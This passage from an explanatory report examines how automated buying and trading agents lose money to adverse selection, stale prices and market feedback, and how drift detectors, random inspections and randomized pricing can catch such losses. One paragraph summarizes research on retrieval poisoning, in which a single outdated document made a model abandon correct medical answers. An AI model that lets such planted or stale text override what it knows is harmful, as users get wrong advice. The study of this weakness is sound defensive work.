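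Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. An agent that takes the first offer avoids the optimizer's curse, since it isn't picking the best-looking of many estimates, but it gives up the benefit of comparing offers. It also rewards sellers for replying quickly, so a contractor who examines the job before quoting may lose the job to one who sends a poor offer at once.

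### Betting against well-informed prices

Sports betting tests forecasting against odds that already contain a great deal of information. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated bankroll for the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays, an agent saw the bookmakers' odds near kickoff and had to place at least one bet. It could write and run its own forecasting programs and received results and player statistics after each matchday.

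Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only three of 25 attempts ended with a profit, and several models went broke at least once. An agent that bet a penny on each matchday would have beaten every model's average, because it could have lost at most £1.20 of its £220 starting money, or about half a percent.

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing bets that make a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. If p is the chance of winning and r is the profit on a successful £1 bet, the rule is to stake this share of the bankroll:

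(rp − (1 − p))/r.

Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning and a successful £1 bet returns £1.90, including the stake. The bet loses 5% on average. An agent that estimates the chance at 56% expects to gain 6.4%, and under the formula it stakes about 7% of its money. Underestimating the team's chance doesn't offset this error, because it makes a bet against the team look too attractive. The agent therefore chooses bets because of its errors, as the program in the optimizer's-curse example chose laptops.

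These agents lost because their forecasts weren't accurate enough to overcome well-informed odds and the bookmakers' built-in charge of about 5.3%. The odds came from historical records, so the bookmakers couldn't respond to the agents, and no one persuaded the agents to make bad bets. Grady and colleagues also found that the agents adapted poorly and made little allowance for errors in their own estimates.

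Specialists with experience at betting funds helped write a scoring guide for the agents' strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with only 26.5% of the available points. Giving it research papers on betting, or running it in Anthropic's own coding software, didn't make it profitable. The models tested came out well after the season ended in May 2024, so they had probably seen some of its results in training, which may have made the test easier than betting on future matches.

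### When one side has a better agent

When both sides of a deal use agents, the weaker agent may get a worse price even if it knows as much about the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this in an office market where Claude agents traded employees' belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same 69 people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged real goods based on one of the all-Opus runs.

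For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rank the results, without telling them which model had represented them in each run. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third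 of the time.

People outside an experiment would find it even harder to notice, because they see only the deal their own agent made. They could compare their prices with those of similar goods, but a used bike or painting may have no close match. The employees also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard, because aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on what buyers paid, or on what sellers received after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices.

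For a company that resells what it buys, such differences could exceed its profit. In the acceptance model's base case, the buyer sets a 5% margin and keeps 1% after selection. Paying 12% more would turn that profit into a loss, even if the agent valued every item correctly. The disadvantage may not be limited to haggling. Galanis also cites a 2026 study by Saxena and others in which advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones in simulated asset markets.

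The counterparty didn't cause every mistake. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Its instructions came from an interview of less than ten minutes, and it couldn't ask him anything once trading began.

### What real markets would add

In a real market, people who find a weakness can keep using it. Suppose a shop's agent makes $1 on each of 99 ordinary customers and loses $10 to one who has found an outdated price. The shop is still $89 ahead, but if that customer comes back 49 more times before anyone corrects the price, it is $401 behind. Anthropic's staff were testing an office shop, partly for fun, and the sellers in Project Deal were volunteers with $100 budgets, so neither group had much reason to repeat a profitable trick on a large scale.

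None of these experiments combined a hidden change in value with sellers who knew about it. Lotfi and colleagues gave their agents the new price limits, and Galanis explained how the three facts determined the answer. A direct test of staleness would give an agent last year's prices, change the market without telling it, and let sellers who know today's prices choose which offers to accept. The loss per purchase would measure both how much the agent relied on old prices and how well it took into account which sellers accepted its offers.

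Live trading contests avoid the risk that a model was trained on the results, but they are usually too short to distinguish skill from luck. Grady and colleagues mention one called AI-Trader, which covers American shares and cryptocurrencies. Suppose an agent's investments typically move by 2% a day. Over 20 trading days, chance alone will typically move its total by about 9% in either direction. If skill adds 1% a month, the gain from skill would take about 27 years to reach twice the typical effect of chance.

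Evidence from investment firms is more encouraging. Galanis cites a 2026 study by Sheng and others, who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than other funds, after adjusting for risk. But it's unclear how much the AI contributed, because those funds also have professional managers, paid data and rules about how much to stake, and the better funds may have been quicker to adopt AI.

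New models also come out faster than researchers can test them. The most recent ones in these studies date from spring 2026, and the auction losses came from a model nearly two years older. In Galanis's results, the April models solved every market in the medium version, but in the hardest version they solved a slightly smaller share than the January models did. It is therefore risky to assume either that newer models have the same weaknesses or that they have overcome them.

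Ordinary trading accounts may provide better evidence. The American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. A broker could measure how much those agents lose to faster or better-informed traders by comparing the price of each trade with the market price at that moment and a few seconds later.

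## Detecting that the environment has changed before losses arrive

A broker can compare a share trade with the market price within seconds, but a company that buys laptops or houses doesn't know how much it has lost until it resells them. By then it may own hundreds more that it bought at the same outdated prices. Resale results also cover only the items it bought. To stop in time, an agent needs signals that arrive sooner, though none of them detects every kind of change.

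### Which signals arrive first

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the goods | Before the offer | A new mix of goods | A change in the value of the same goods |
| Acceptance rate | Minutes to days after the offer | Overvaluation, or a change in sellers' alternatives | Larger errors that leave the rate unchanged |
| Inspection findings | Days, often before payment | Hidden faults | A general fall in prices, unless the inspector also checks the market |
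| Early markouts | Seconds for shares, weeks for houses | A general fall in prices | Faults in a particular item |
| Final results | Weeks for laptops, months for houses, up to years for insurance | The actual profit or loss | The value of items the agent didn't buy |

A markout is the profit or loss on a trade measured against the market price a fixed time later. The laptop program could compare what it paid last Monday with what the same laptop model sells for this Monday. That would reveal a general fall in prices within a week, but it would not reveal that a laptop the program bought had a worn battery.

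*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows what can happen when an operator relies on the first and last rows of the table. It gradually changed the data reaching a model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but monitors on the 22 inputs gave no reliable warning. An alarm based on outcomes went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately, but never went off if they were delayed by a month. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any delayed outcomes could have arrived by the end, but an automated buyer could make many purchases in that time.

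Some monitoring software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's confidence scores instead of waiting for outcomes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that these estimates typically become too optimistic when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

### Results from accepted deals only

Deals that never happened produce no results, not even late ones. This is the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its machine-learning form to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and others, and a medical form, verification bias, to 1983. Doctors order a definitive test mainly for patients who already seem ill, so results from those patients misrepresent how well a quicker test works for everyone.

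Retraining on selective labels can make a model worse even in a market that never changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves this with an example, restated here in terms of loans. Suppose every applicant would repay, nine in ten are employees, and the rest are self-employed. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. This number raises the scores of self-employed applicants and lowers those of employees by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero.

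If the number starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the self-employed. They all repay, so retraining on their loans pushes the number to its maximum. If the lender had results for every applicant, the best value would have been zero, which accepts everyone. The lender's records show no defaults, so an alarm based on them would never go off, even though the lender was turning away 90% of its good customers.

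The proposed remedy is to assume a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants and train the model against the worst case. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. The guarantee weakens as the lender rejects more people and as the assumed range widens.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

The acceptance rate avoids this gap because the agent learns how every seller responds. But responses vary by chance, so the agent has to decide when a run of acceptances is long enough to indicate a change. A standard method for this is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

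CUSUM compares two descriptions of the data: p₀, the probabilities before a change, and p₁, the probabilities after it. After each observation x, it updates a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))).

The logarithm is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The score can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, h.

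In the base case of the acceptance model, half of the sellers accept. If the buyer's model begins to overvalue everything by 3%, 72.6% accept. Each acceptance then adds log(0.726/0.5), or 0.373, to the score, and each refusal subtracts 0.600. Before the change, the average step is −0.114, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average step is +0.106, which is the information per offer, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats.

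With h at 6.9, the alarm takes about 6.9/0.106, or 65, offers to sound after a change. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives two bounds that make this more exact. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^h, or about 1,000 offers here, and the average delay after a real change is at most 74 offers, whatever happened before the change.

A home-buying company that makes ten offers a day would get its alarm after about 65 offers, or about a week, while resales take about three months. If the houses are worth $300,000 and the company overvalues them by 3%, it loses roughly $630 per offer. That is about $41,000 by the time of the alarm, compared with about $570,000 over the 900 offers it would make in three months.

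### False alarms against delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. In this example, adding 1 to h multiplies the guaranteed average time to a false alarm by about 2.7 and adds between nine and ten offers to the delay. A threshold of 9.2 raises that guaranteed time from 1,000 offers to 10,000 and the delay from 65 offers to 87. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same required average time to a false alarm.

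The proof assumes that the operator knows both sets of probabilities. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the model overvalues by 1% instead of 3%, acceptance rises only to 58%, the information per offer falls to 0.0126 nats, and detection takes about 550 offers. An alarm designed for a rise to 73% may never detect this smaller rise, because its score tends to fall whenever acceptance is below 62%.

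An operator can run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different change. One should be designed to detect falls, such as a drop from 50% to 27% when sellers need the agent less, which is as easy to detect as the rise to 73%. But each extra CUSUM can raise its own false alarms. To run 20 without more false alarms overall, the operator has to add about 3 to each threshold, which adds about 28 offers to the delay in the main example.

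The guarantees also assume that observations are independent, which is rarely true in practice because sellers behave differently at weekends and the same news affects nearby houses. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled data and then ran two data streams in their original order. Between 68% and 99% of the runs produced false alarms. Thresholds fitted to the original order prevented these false alarms, but the alarms then detected almost none of the changes the researchers had introduced. An operator should therefore test an alarm on several unshuffled months of its own records before relying on the formula.

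### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. For an agent, the two sets are usually the inputs from its training data and from recent cases.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a recent sample with the training sample, one numerical input at a time. For laptop age, it calculates the share of each sample that is no older than one year, two years and so on, and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 200 recent laptops and a much larger training sample, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points would occur by chance 5% of the time, so a gap that large raises an alarm.

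Testing each input separately can miss a change in how the inputs relate to each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all of the inputs together, using a formula that scores the similarity of two cases. It adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. With a suitable formula, the value for the full distributions, which the samples only estimate, is zero only if the distributions are identical.

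These tests limit the false-alarm rate to a chosen level, such as 5%, for a single comparison of independent samples. An operator who tests 14 unrelated inputs a day at that level has a 51% daily chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps that chance to at most 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Neither test can detect a change in value or in sellers' alternatives that leaves the inputs unchanged.

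Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data. One method tested was the population stability index (PSI), which lenders often use. PSI sorts each input's values into bins, usually ten, and adds up the differences between each bin's old and new shares of cases. With no real change in the data, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. Chance alone explains these alarms, because with ten bins and a large reference sample, the index averages about 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 cases that is 0.18, and the usual alarm level is 0.2.

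Singh then gradually shifted the recorded ages by up to 20 years. The KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while MMD with its default settings detected almost nothing, because one changed input barely affected the overall similarity. The false-alarm figures for the KS test are less convincing. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but Singh counted at most 0.4, and the correction for multiple tests did not change the counts.

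MMD did better on a different kind of change, the disappearance of one category from the data. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced an older benchmark of image collections, using samples of 1,000. On handwritten digits, MMD detected the change in 60% of tests, and versions of the KS test detected it in at most 27%. On small color photographs, the figures were 27% and 13%. An operator therefore needs some idea of the change it has to detect before choosing a test.

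Even an alarm that uses outcomes may not identify the kind of change. *What Changed?* (2026) simulated some data streams in which the mix of cases changed and others in which the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed. Several standard error-based detectors, adjusted to avoid false alarms on unchanged data, still raised alarms when only the mix had changed, which would wrongly suggest that the old rule no longer held. A monitor that tracked the two kinds of change separately made no mistakes, but it took 500 to 1,650 cases to respond. Its developers designed the test, and the simulated rules were simple, so the monitor might do worse on real prices.

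### Betting that something has changed

*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using conformal test martingales to decide when to retrain a model. The method works like a game in which a tester bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It doesn't require a description of the data before or after the change.

First, the tester gives each result a score, such as the resale price minus the forecast. It then ranks the newest score among all scores so far. The rank, p, is the share of scores below the new one, with ties broken at random. If a laptop's resale price falls further below its forecast than almost all earlier ones did, p is close to zero. As long as nothing changes, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, whatever the distribution of prices.

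The tester starts with $1 and bets all of its money on each new rank. A bet on low ranks multiplies that money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if all ranks are equally likely, so the game is fair. If prices fall and p is 0.1 each time, the tester's money grows by 40% with each result and passes $100 after 14. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $100 in a fair game to at most 1%. An operator who sets the alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

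The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly the test detects a change, and this version can be very slow. While nothing changes, the tester typically loses about 4% of its money on each bet. After 1,000 unchanged results it has almost nothing left, and it would then need about 150 results at a rank of 0.1 to reach $100. But the ranks wouldn't stay that low for so long, because the new results become part of the comparison and begin to look normal.

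In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) solve the first problem by starting a new game at every result and combining the winnings. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change rather than in proportion to it. In one simulation, their version detected a late change about 350 times faster. They also give a version that, like CUSUM, guarantees an average time to a false alarm. Its delay is about the logarithm of that time, divided by the information per observation. This matches CUSUM's delay, even though the tester doesn't know the distribution before or after the change.

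The choice of score determines which changes the game can detect. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to reds. With one type of model, the alarm typically went off after 70 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error, and after 222 when it was the absolute error. It took only 29 when the score measured just how far a wine's chemistry was from the training data. However, that score would miss a change in taste that left the chemistry the same, and the error scores would not detect a new kind of wine whose quality the model happened to predict well.

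The guarantee also requires that, if the environment hasn't changed, the scores could have arrived in any order. An agent can break this condition by changing its own behavior. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that keep adapting while they produce the scores used to monitor them. A buyer faces a simpler version of this problem when it changes its margin. In the base case, raising the margin from 5 to 8 increases the average overestimate on purchases from 4.0% to 6.1%, so an alarm based on purchase errors could go off even though the market hasn't changed.

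### Whether language models know their information is old

A language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its information is out of date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) tested six open models on facts that change, such as who coaches a football team, and compared methods for distinguishing facts that had changed since the model's training from facts that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, methods based on uncertainty or on signs of incorrect answers scored 0.49 to 0.57, while a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95. The models evidently contain some information about what is likely to have changed, but an operator needs access to their internals to use it, and the study covered office-holders and owners rather than prices.

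Agents also have trouble judging when to check information again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on whether an agent should look something up again or rely on an earlier answer, given how much time had passed. The 76 situations included share prices and competitive bidding. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people, and guessing would score 50%. Telling the models to consider the time helped most of them only slightly, but training them on such decisions worked better.

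Searching for information can make an answer worse if the search returns an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official advice, law, software and platform rules. A single outdated document made GPT-5.5 abandon 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without help. Adding dates changed little, but stating when the old advice stopped applying led a large Qwen model to switch to the right answer in all 50 test cases, and a large Llama model to do so in at least 47. A price in an agent's records should therefore carry an expiry time as well as a date.

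A price that is accurate when an automated buyer decides can be wrong by the time it pays. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives a limit on what checking beforehand can achieve. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the agent acts, a time Δ after deciding, is at most e^(−λΔ). Suppose a house valuation has a 1% chance each day of becoming seriously wrong, and the purchase completes 30 days after the agreement. The chance that the valuation is still sound at completion is then at most 74%, however carefully the company checked it on the first day.

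An agent needs news that arrives after a decision to learn that the decision has become wrong. In a test with 75 invented decisions, 64% needed changing because of later news. GPT-6.1 Sol made the right final choice 36% of the time with no updates, and 98.7% of the time when a simple text search passed it news that matched each decision. When the news was less directly related, such as a fault at a substation that supplied the chosen restaurant, the search found only 62% of the important items. It found 92% if, when each decision was made, a model had listed the events that would make the choice wrong. A home-buying agent could keep a similar list, including events such as the closure of a large local employer.

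### Random inspections as measurement

In the base case, a rise in error spread from 5 to 8 turned the profit into a loss. No alarm based on the acceptance rate can detect that rise, because the rate shows how many offers are overestimates but not how large the overestimates are.

The agent can measure the errors directly by inspecting a random sample of items, chosen before it knows whether the sellers will accept and inspected whether or not they do. The inspector determines each item's condition and checks its current price. The agent should require sellers to agree to a possible inspection as a condition of receiving an offer, because owners of faulty goods would otherwise refuse inspection and make the sample selective again.

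This takes few inspections. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and the agent raises an alarm when the standard deviation of the errors in its sample exceeds 6.3. With 21 inspections, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true standard deviation is still 5, and about a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 8. An agent that inspects one item in 20 would complete these inspections after 420 offers. If the inspector's valuations have errors with a standard deviation of 3, the agent needs about 31 inspections and a slightly higher alarm level.

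Detecting rare faults requires a larger sample. If a new fault affects one laptop in 50, 21 inspections have a 35% chance of including at least one example. The agent would need 114 inspections for a 90% chance.

An agent can also detect larger errors by making small random changes to its prices, without anyone inspecting the goods. Suppose it randomly uses a margin of 3 for half of its offers and 7 for the other half. At an error spread of 5, 66% of sellers accept the higher offers (those with a margin of 3) and 34% accept the lower ones. At a spread of 8, 60% accept the higher offers and 40% accept the lower ones. The average acceptance rate is 50% in both cases, but the gap shrinks from about 31 points to 20 because a change of a few dollars affects acceptance less when the errors are larger.

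Detecting this with the same 5% and 90% chances takes about 620 offers. While the test runs, the base-case profit falls from $51 to $35 per 100 offers. The result is also harder to interpret than an inspection, because the gap would also shrink if sellers came to differ more in how urgently they needed cash. That change in sellers would help the agent, whereas larger errors hurt it, so a smaller gap is a reason to inspect more goods before changing prices.

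### Changes the agent causes itself

Some of the changes an agent detects will be responses to its own offers. Suppose half of all laptops have new batteries and are worth $440, while the rest are worth $380. Before the program existed, sellers had no reason to lie about batteries, so a claim of a new battery added $60 to a laptop's expected value. The program pays that $60 premium, and half of the owners with old batteries start making the same claim. Of every 100 laptops, 75 now come with the claim, but only 50 of those have new batteries. The claim now adds only $40 to a laptop's expected value, so the program overpays by an average of $20 for each laptop sold with it.

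Computer scientists call this strategic classification, in which people change how they appear to a model without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. It is one form of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it is used on. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of borrowers who adjust their finances to get a better credit score until the score no longer works.

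Retraining can fix the laptop program if sellers don't respond too strongly. It first cuts the premium to $40, which makes lying less worthwhile. If the share of owners who lie is proportional to the premium, a third of those with old batteries now lie, and the claim is worth $45. Further retraining settles the premium at about $44. The model is then "performatively stable", meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. Near $44, a $1 change in the premium moves the next premium by only about 27 cents. If it moved the next premium by more than $1, the premium would swing back and forth instead of settling.

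This change shows up in the inputs as a rise in the share of listings that claim a new battery, from 50% to 75%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 would detect it after about 53 listings, well before the program resold anything. The CUSUM wouldn't show whether sellers were lying or had bought new batteries, but inspecting a few randomly chosen batteries would.

Zillow's published home valuations, called Zestimates, influence the prices that its algorithm later uses as data. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. To test for this influence, they used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and the published values moved suddenly for reasons unrelated to the homes. Comparing valuations with prices would not have been enough, because a better house has a higher value on both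 measures.

A 1% higher Zestimate raised the owner's asking price by 0.733%. For a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate also raised the sale price by 0.081%. Zillow then used the new asking and sale prices to update its valuations of that home and similar ones nearby, so an overestimate could raise some of the prices that later seemed to confirm it.

Fu and colleagues found that such errors fade. Each effect is less than one for one, so an error shrinks at every step, and averaging over several comparable homes shrinks it further. They checked this using the start of the pandemic in March 2020, which temporarily pushed prices too high in some zip codes and too low in others. The gaps closed within a few months. That is reassuring for the housing market as a whole, but a company that resells houses after three months could still lose money on errors that last that long.

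In financial markets, the feedback can come from all the traders' models together. *Performative Market Making* (Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre, 2025) models dealers whose trading moves prices towards the theory they all use. In such a market, a model fits recent prices well partly because so many dealers trade on it.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, separates this process into stages. Each investor in the model has private information about an asset and an algorithm's forecast based on public data. When the algorithm improves, the private information adds less to the forecast, so investors trade on it less and prices reveal less of it. The precision with which prices convey private information falls from 2.47 before the better algorithm arrives to 2.26 when investors first use it, and to 2.07 once they have retrained on the new prices.

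Between those last two stages, the changed prices enter everyone's data, so forecasts shift even if nobody retrains. In one example, much of the further loss came from investors who had kept the weaker algorithm but retrained it on prices that others had changed. An operator whose own algorithm hasn't changed therefore still can't rule out algorithms as the cause of a shift in market data. In simulated markets with neural networks, some parts of the models kept drifting as the models were repeatedly retrained on fresh data, so an operator may have no stable period to use as a reference.

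### What this does to backtests

A backtest applies a model to past data to estimate how well the model would have performed. In the battery example, a backtest on listings from before the program existed would show that the $60 premium was exactly right, because those sellers had no reason to lie. Once in use, the same model would overpay by $20 on every claim.

More historical data wouldn't help. Schmitt (2026) proves in *Algometrics* that past data can't reveal how a model will perform once people act on its forecasts if nobody took such actions when the data were recorded. The records would be identical whether the market barely reacts to the model's trades or reacts strongly.

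Backtesting can also lead a trader to choose the wrong model. In one of Schmitt's examples, a signal predicts price changes, and a bold model forecasts the full change while a cautious one forecasts only a quarter of it. On past data, the average squared error is 0.25 for the bold model and 0.81 for the cautious one. But trades based on the forecasts push prices the other way, and the effect grows as more money follows the model. At full adoption, the bold model's error is 2.07 and the cautious one's is 0.42. The cautious model is more accurate once adoption passes 44%. These figures depend on invented settings, but selecting models by backtest favors the bold one at any level of adoption.

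Schmitt shows that randomly varying an agent's actions can reveal its effect on the market, at least over short periods and when the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the action. For instance, a trader could randomly vary the size of its orders. The laptop program would have to randomize by city, paying the battery premium in only some cities. If it randomized by seller within a city, sellers who shared tips would claim new batteries whether or not their own offers included the premium, and the comparison would show no effect.

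## Pricing in the selection and limiting what is committed

An agent can vary its offers at random to learn both how it affects the market and how much to lower its estimate of an item's value when a seller accepts. It can then set a margin that allows for adverse selection. Even a good estimate can be wrong, so the agent also needs to limit how much it commits before results arrive.

### Estimating value given acceptance

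The program that bid $37.50 for Company T correctly forecast that the average company would be worth $75 to the buyer. It needed to forecast how much a company would be worth to the buyer if its owners accepted a particular bid.

Training on completed deals supplies this only if the model also uses the bid as an input. Suppose the program has records of many past bids, chosen at random between $0 and $100, and the companies it bought were worth $50 on average. If it uses that one figure for every purchase, it bids $25 and loses a quarter of what it pays on average. If the model includes the bid, it learns that a purchase is worth 75% of the bid on average, so the program bids nothing because any bid would lose money.

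A test on only one range of values can fail to reveal that a buyer ignores selection. In another of the Holt and Sherman experiments that Cohen and Li analyze, the company was worth between $1 and $3 to its owner. A buyer who ignored selection would have bid $2, which was also the best bid.

Past offers are rarely random. A technician may raise the offer for laptops that look well kept without recording why, and a model trained on those records will predict that paying more brings in much better laptops. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (2023) describes a similar problem at banks, where the existing pricing policy biases the data on how customers respond to prices. It models the price as a treatment whose effect the bank has to estimate. The most direct solution is to choose some prices at random.

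In the acceptance model, two randomly assigned margins are enough to estimate σ, b and d. Suppose that, as in the earlier pricing test, 65.5% of sellers accept at a margin of 3 and 34.5% at a margin of 7. On a bell curve, those shares put the cutoffs 0.4 standard deviations below and above the average error. The difference of 4 between the margins therefore equals 0.8 standard deviations, so σ is 5. Half of the sellers would accept at a margin of 5, so d + b = 5.

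The buyer can separate d from the bias, b, using resale prices but not acceptance rates. With a σ of 5 and no bias, the average overestimate on purchases should be 2.8% at the narrow margin and 5.3% at the wide one. If the overestimates calculated from resale prices match those figures, b is zero and d is 5. If both are 2 points higher, b is 2 and d is 3.

This is a simple version of a correction that the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that sellers will all accept about the same discount. If their discounts instead varied with a standard deviation of 5, the overestimates would be only 2.2% and 3.5%, because more of the sales would depend on the seller's urgency. A smaller gap than expected between the two figures is a sign that selection is weaker than the simple model assumes.

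The agent has to buy things to learn what they are worth. *Online learning in repeated auctions* (2015) points out that higher bids bring more information but also more risk of the winner's curse. *Causal Interventions in Bond Multi-Dealer-to-Client Platforms* (2025) describes bond trades in which a client asks several dealers for quotes and the winner also learns the second-best quote, called the cover price. A dealer that keeps beating the cover price by a wide margin may be using an outdated price.

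Lenders often fill the gap in their records by guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found that this improved credit-scoring models only modestly, and that correcting the evaluation of a model helped more. Their results suggested that using a corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

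A lender could approve a few rejected applicants at random to see whether they repay. This evidence would help more than a better guess because it would narrow the range of repayment rates that the worst-case training in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* has to assume. For a linear model, halving the average width of that range halves the limit on how far one round of this training can differ from training on every outcome.

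### Separating selection from incentives

A high interest rate can attract riskier borrowers and can also give any borrower less reason to repay. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these two effects with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year.

In 2003 the lender mailed loan offers to 57,533 former clients at randomly chosen rates, from 3.25% a month up to each client's usual rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 were approved. Some then learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. Selection was measured by comparing defaults among borrowers who paid the same low rate but had responded to different offers. Among borrowers who had responded to the same high offer, only incentives differed between those who paid different rates.

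Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that incentives affected repayment and weaker evidence of selection. They roughly estimate that weak incentives caused 13% to 21% of defaults. We can't tell from this result how strong selection is among strangers, because everyone in the experiment had already borrowed from this lender and repaid well. The lender also wrote to about 8,000 people it didn't know, but only three responded.

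The remedy depends on whether the problem is adverse selection or incentives. Screening helps with adverse selection, and offering cheaper future loans to borrowers who repay helps with incentives. A laptop buyer mostly faces adverse selection, because a laptop changes little between the offer and the sale.

### When to reprice and when to refuse

Once the agent knows σ and d, it can find the most profitable margin. Widening the margin slightly loses the sellers who were only just willing to accept, each of whom would have given the agent the whole discount, d. In return, the agent pays slightly less for everything else it buys. The two effects balance when

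λ(a) = σ/d.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which items are worth $100, d is 5 and the model has no bias.

| | σ = 5 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even margin | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Acceptance at break-even | 68% | 29% |
| Most profitable margin | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Acceptance at that margin | 38% | 14% |
| Profit per 100 offers | $58 | $13 |

Even with the best possible repricing, the rise in σ removes more than three-quarters of the profit before appraisal costs. If each appraisal costs 20 cents, the agent makes $38 per 100 offers when σ is 5 and loses $7 when σ is 8, in which case it should stop making offers on these goods.

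The case for refusing is even stronger when the seller's discount is smaller. If σ stays at 5 and d drops to 2, the best margin is 12.7. Fewer than 2% of sellers accept, and the agent earns about 34 cents per 100 offers before costs.

Repricing can also fail because it changes which goods are on sale. In Akerlof's used-car market, each price cut leads the owners of the best remaining cars to withdraw them, so the new price is right only for the cars that were on sale before the cut. A buyer that can foresee this should inspect the cars or stay out.

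Opendoor told investors that "arbitrarily increasing spread", or widening its margin, had hurt it. The acceptance model suggests this is because a wider margin first loses the sellers whose houses the company has overvalued least. According to Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company narrowed its spreads that autumn while becoming more selective and rebuilding its inspections. Opendoor (2026) reported that its contribution margin, its profit on homes after their direct costs, reached a low in September 2025 and then improved every month. The timing is consistent with narrower spreads having helped, but the company changed several things at once, and the first homes resold from a new group of purchases tend to be the most profitable.

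### Reducing the seller's advantage

An agent can try to learn more, or make the seller bear the cost of what the seller hides, instead of adjusting its price for what it doesn't know. Every method deters some sellers, though not always the ones the agent wants to avoid.

Inspecting items before committing to buy reduces σ. If inspection cuts σ from 8 to 3 while d stays at 5, the best margin falls from 13.7 to 4, acceptance rises from 14% to 63%, and profit per 100 offers rises from $13 to $139. Inspecting every item is then worth up to $1.26 per $100 of value, or about $5 for a $400 laptop and $3,800 for a $300,000 house.

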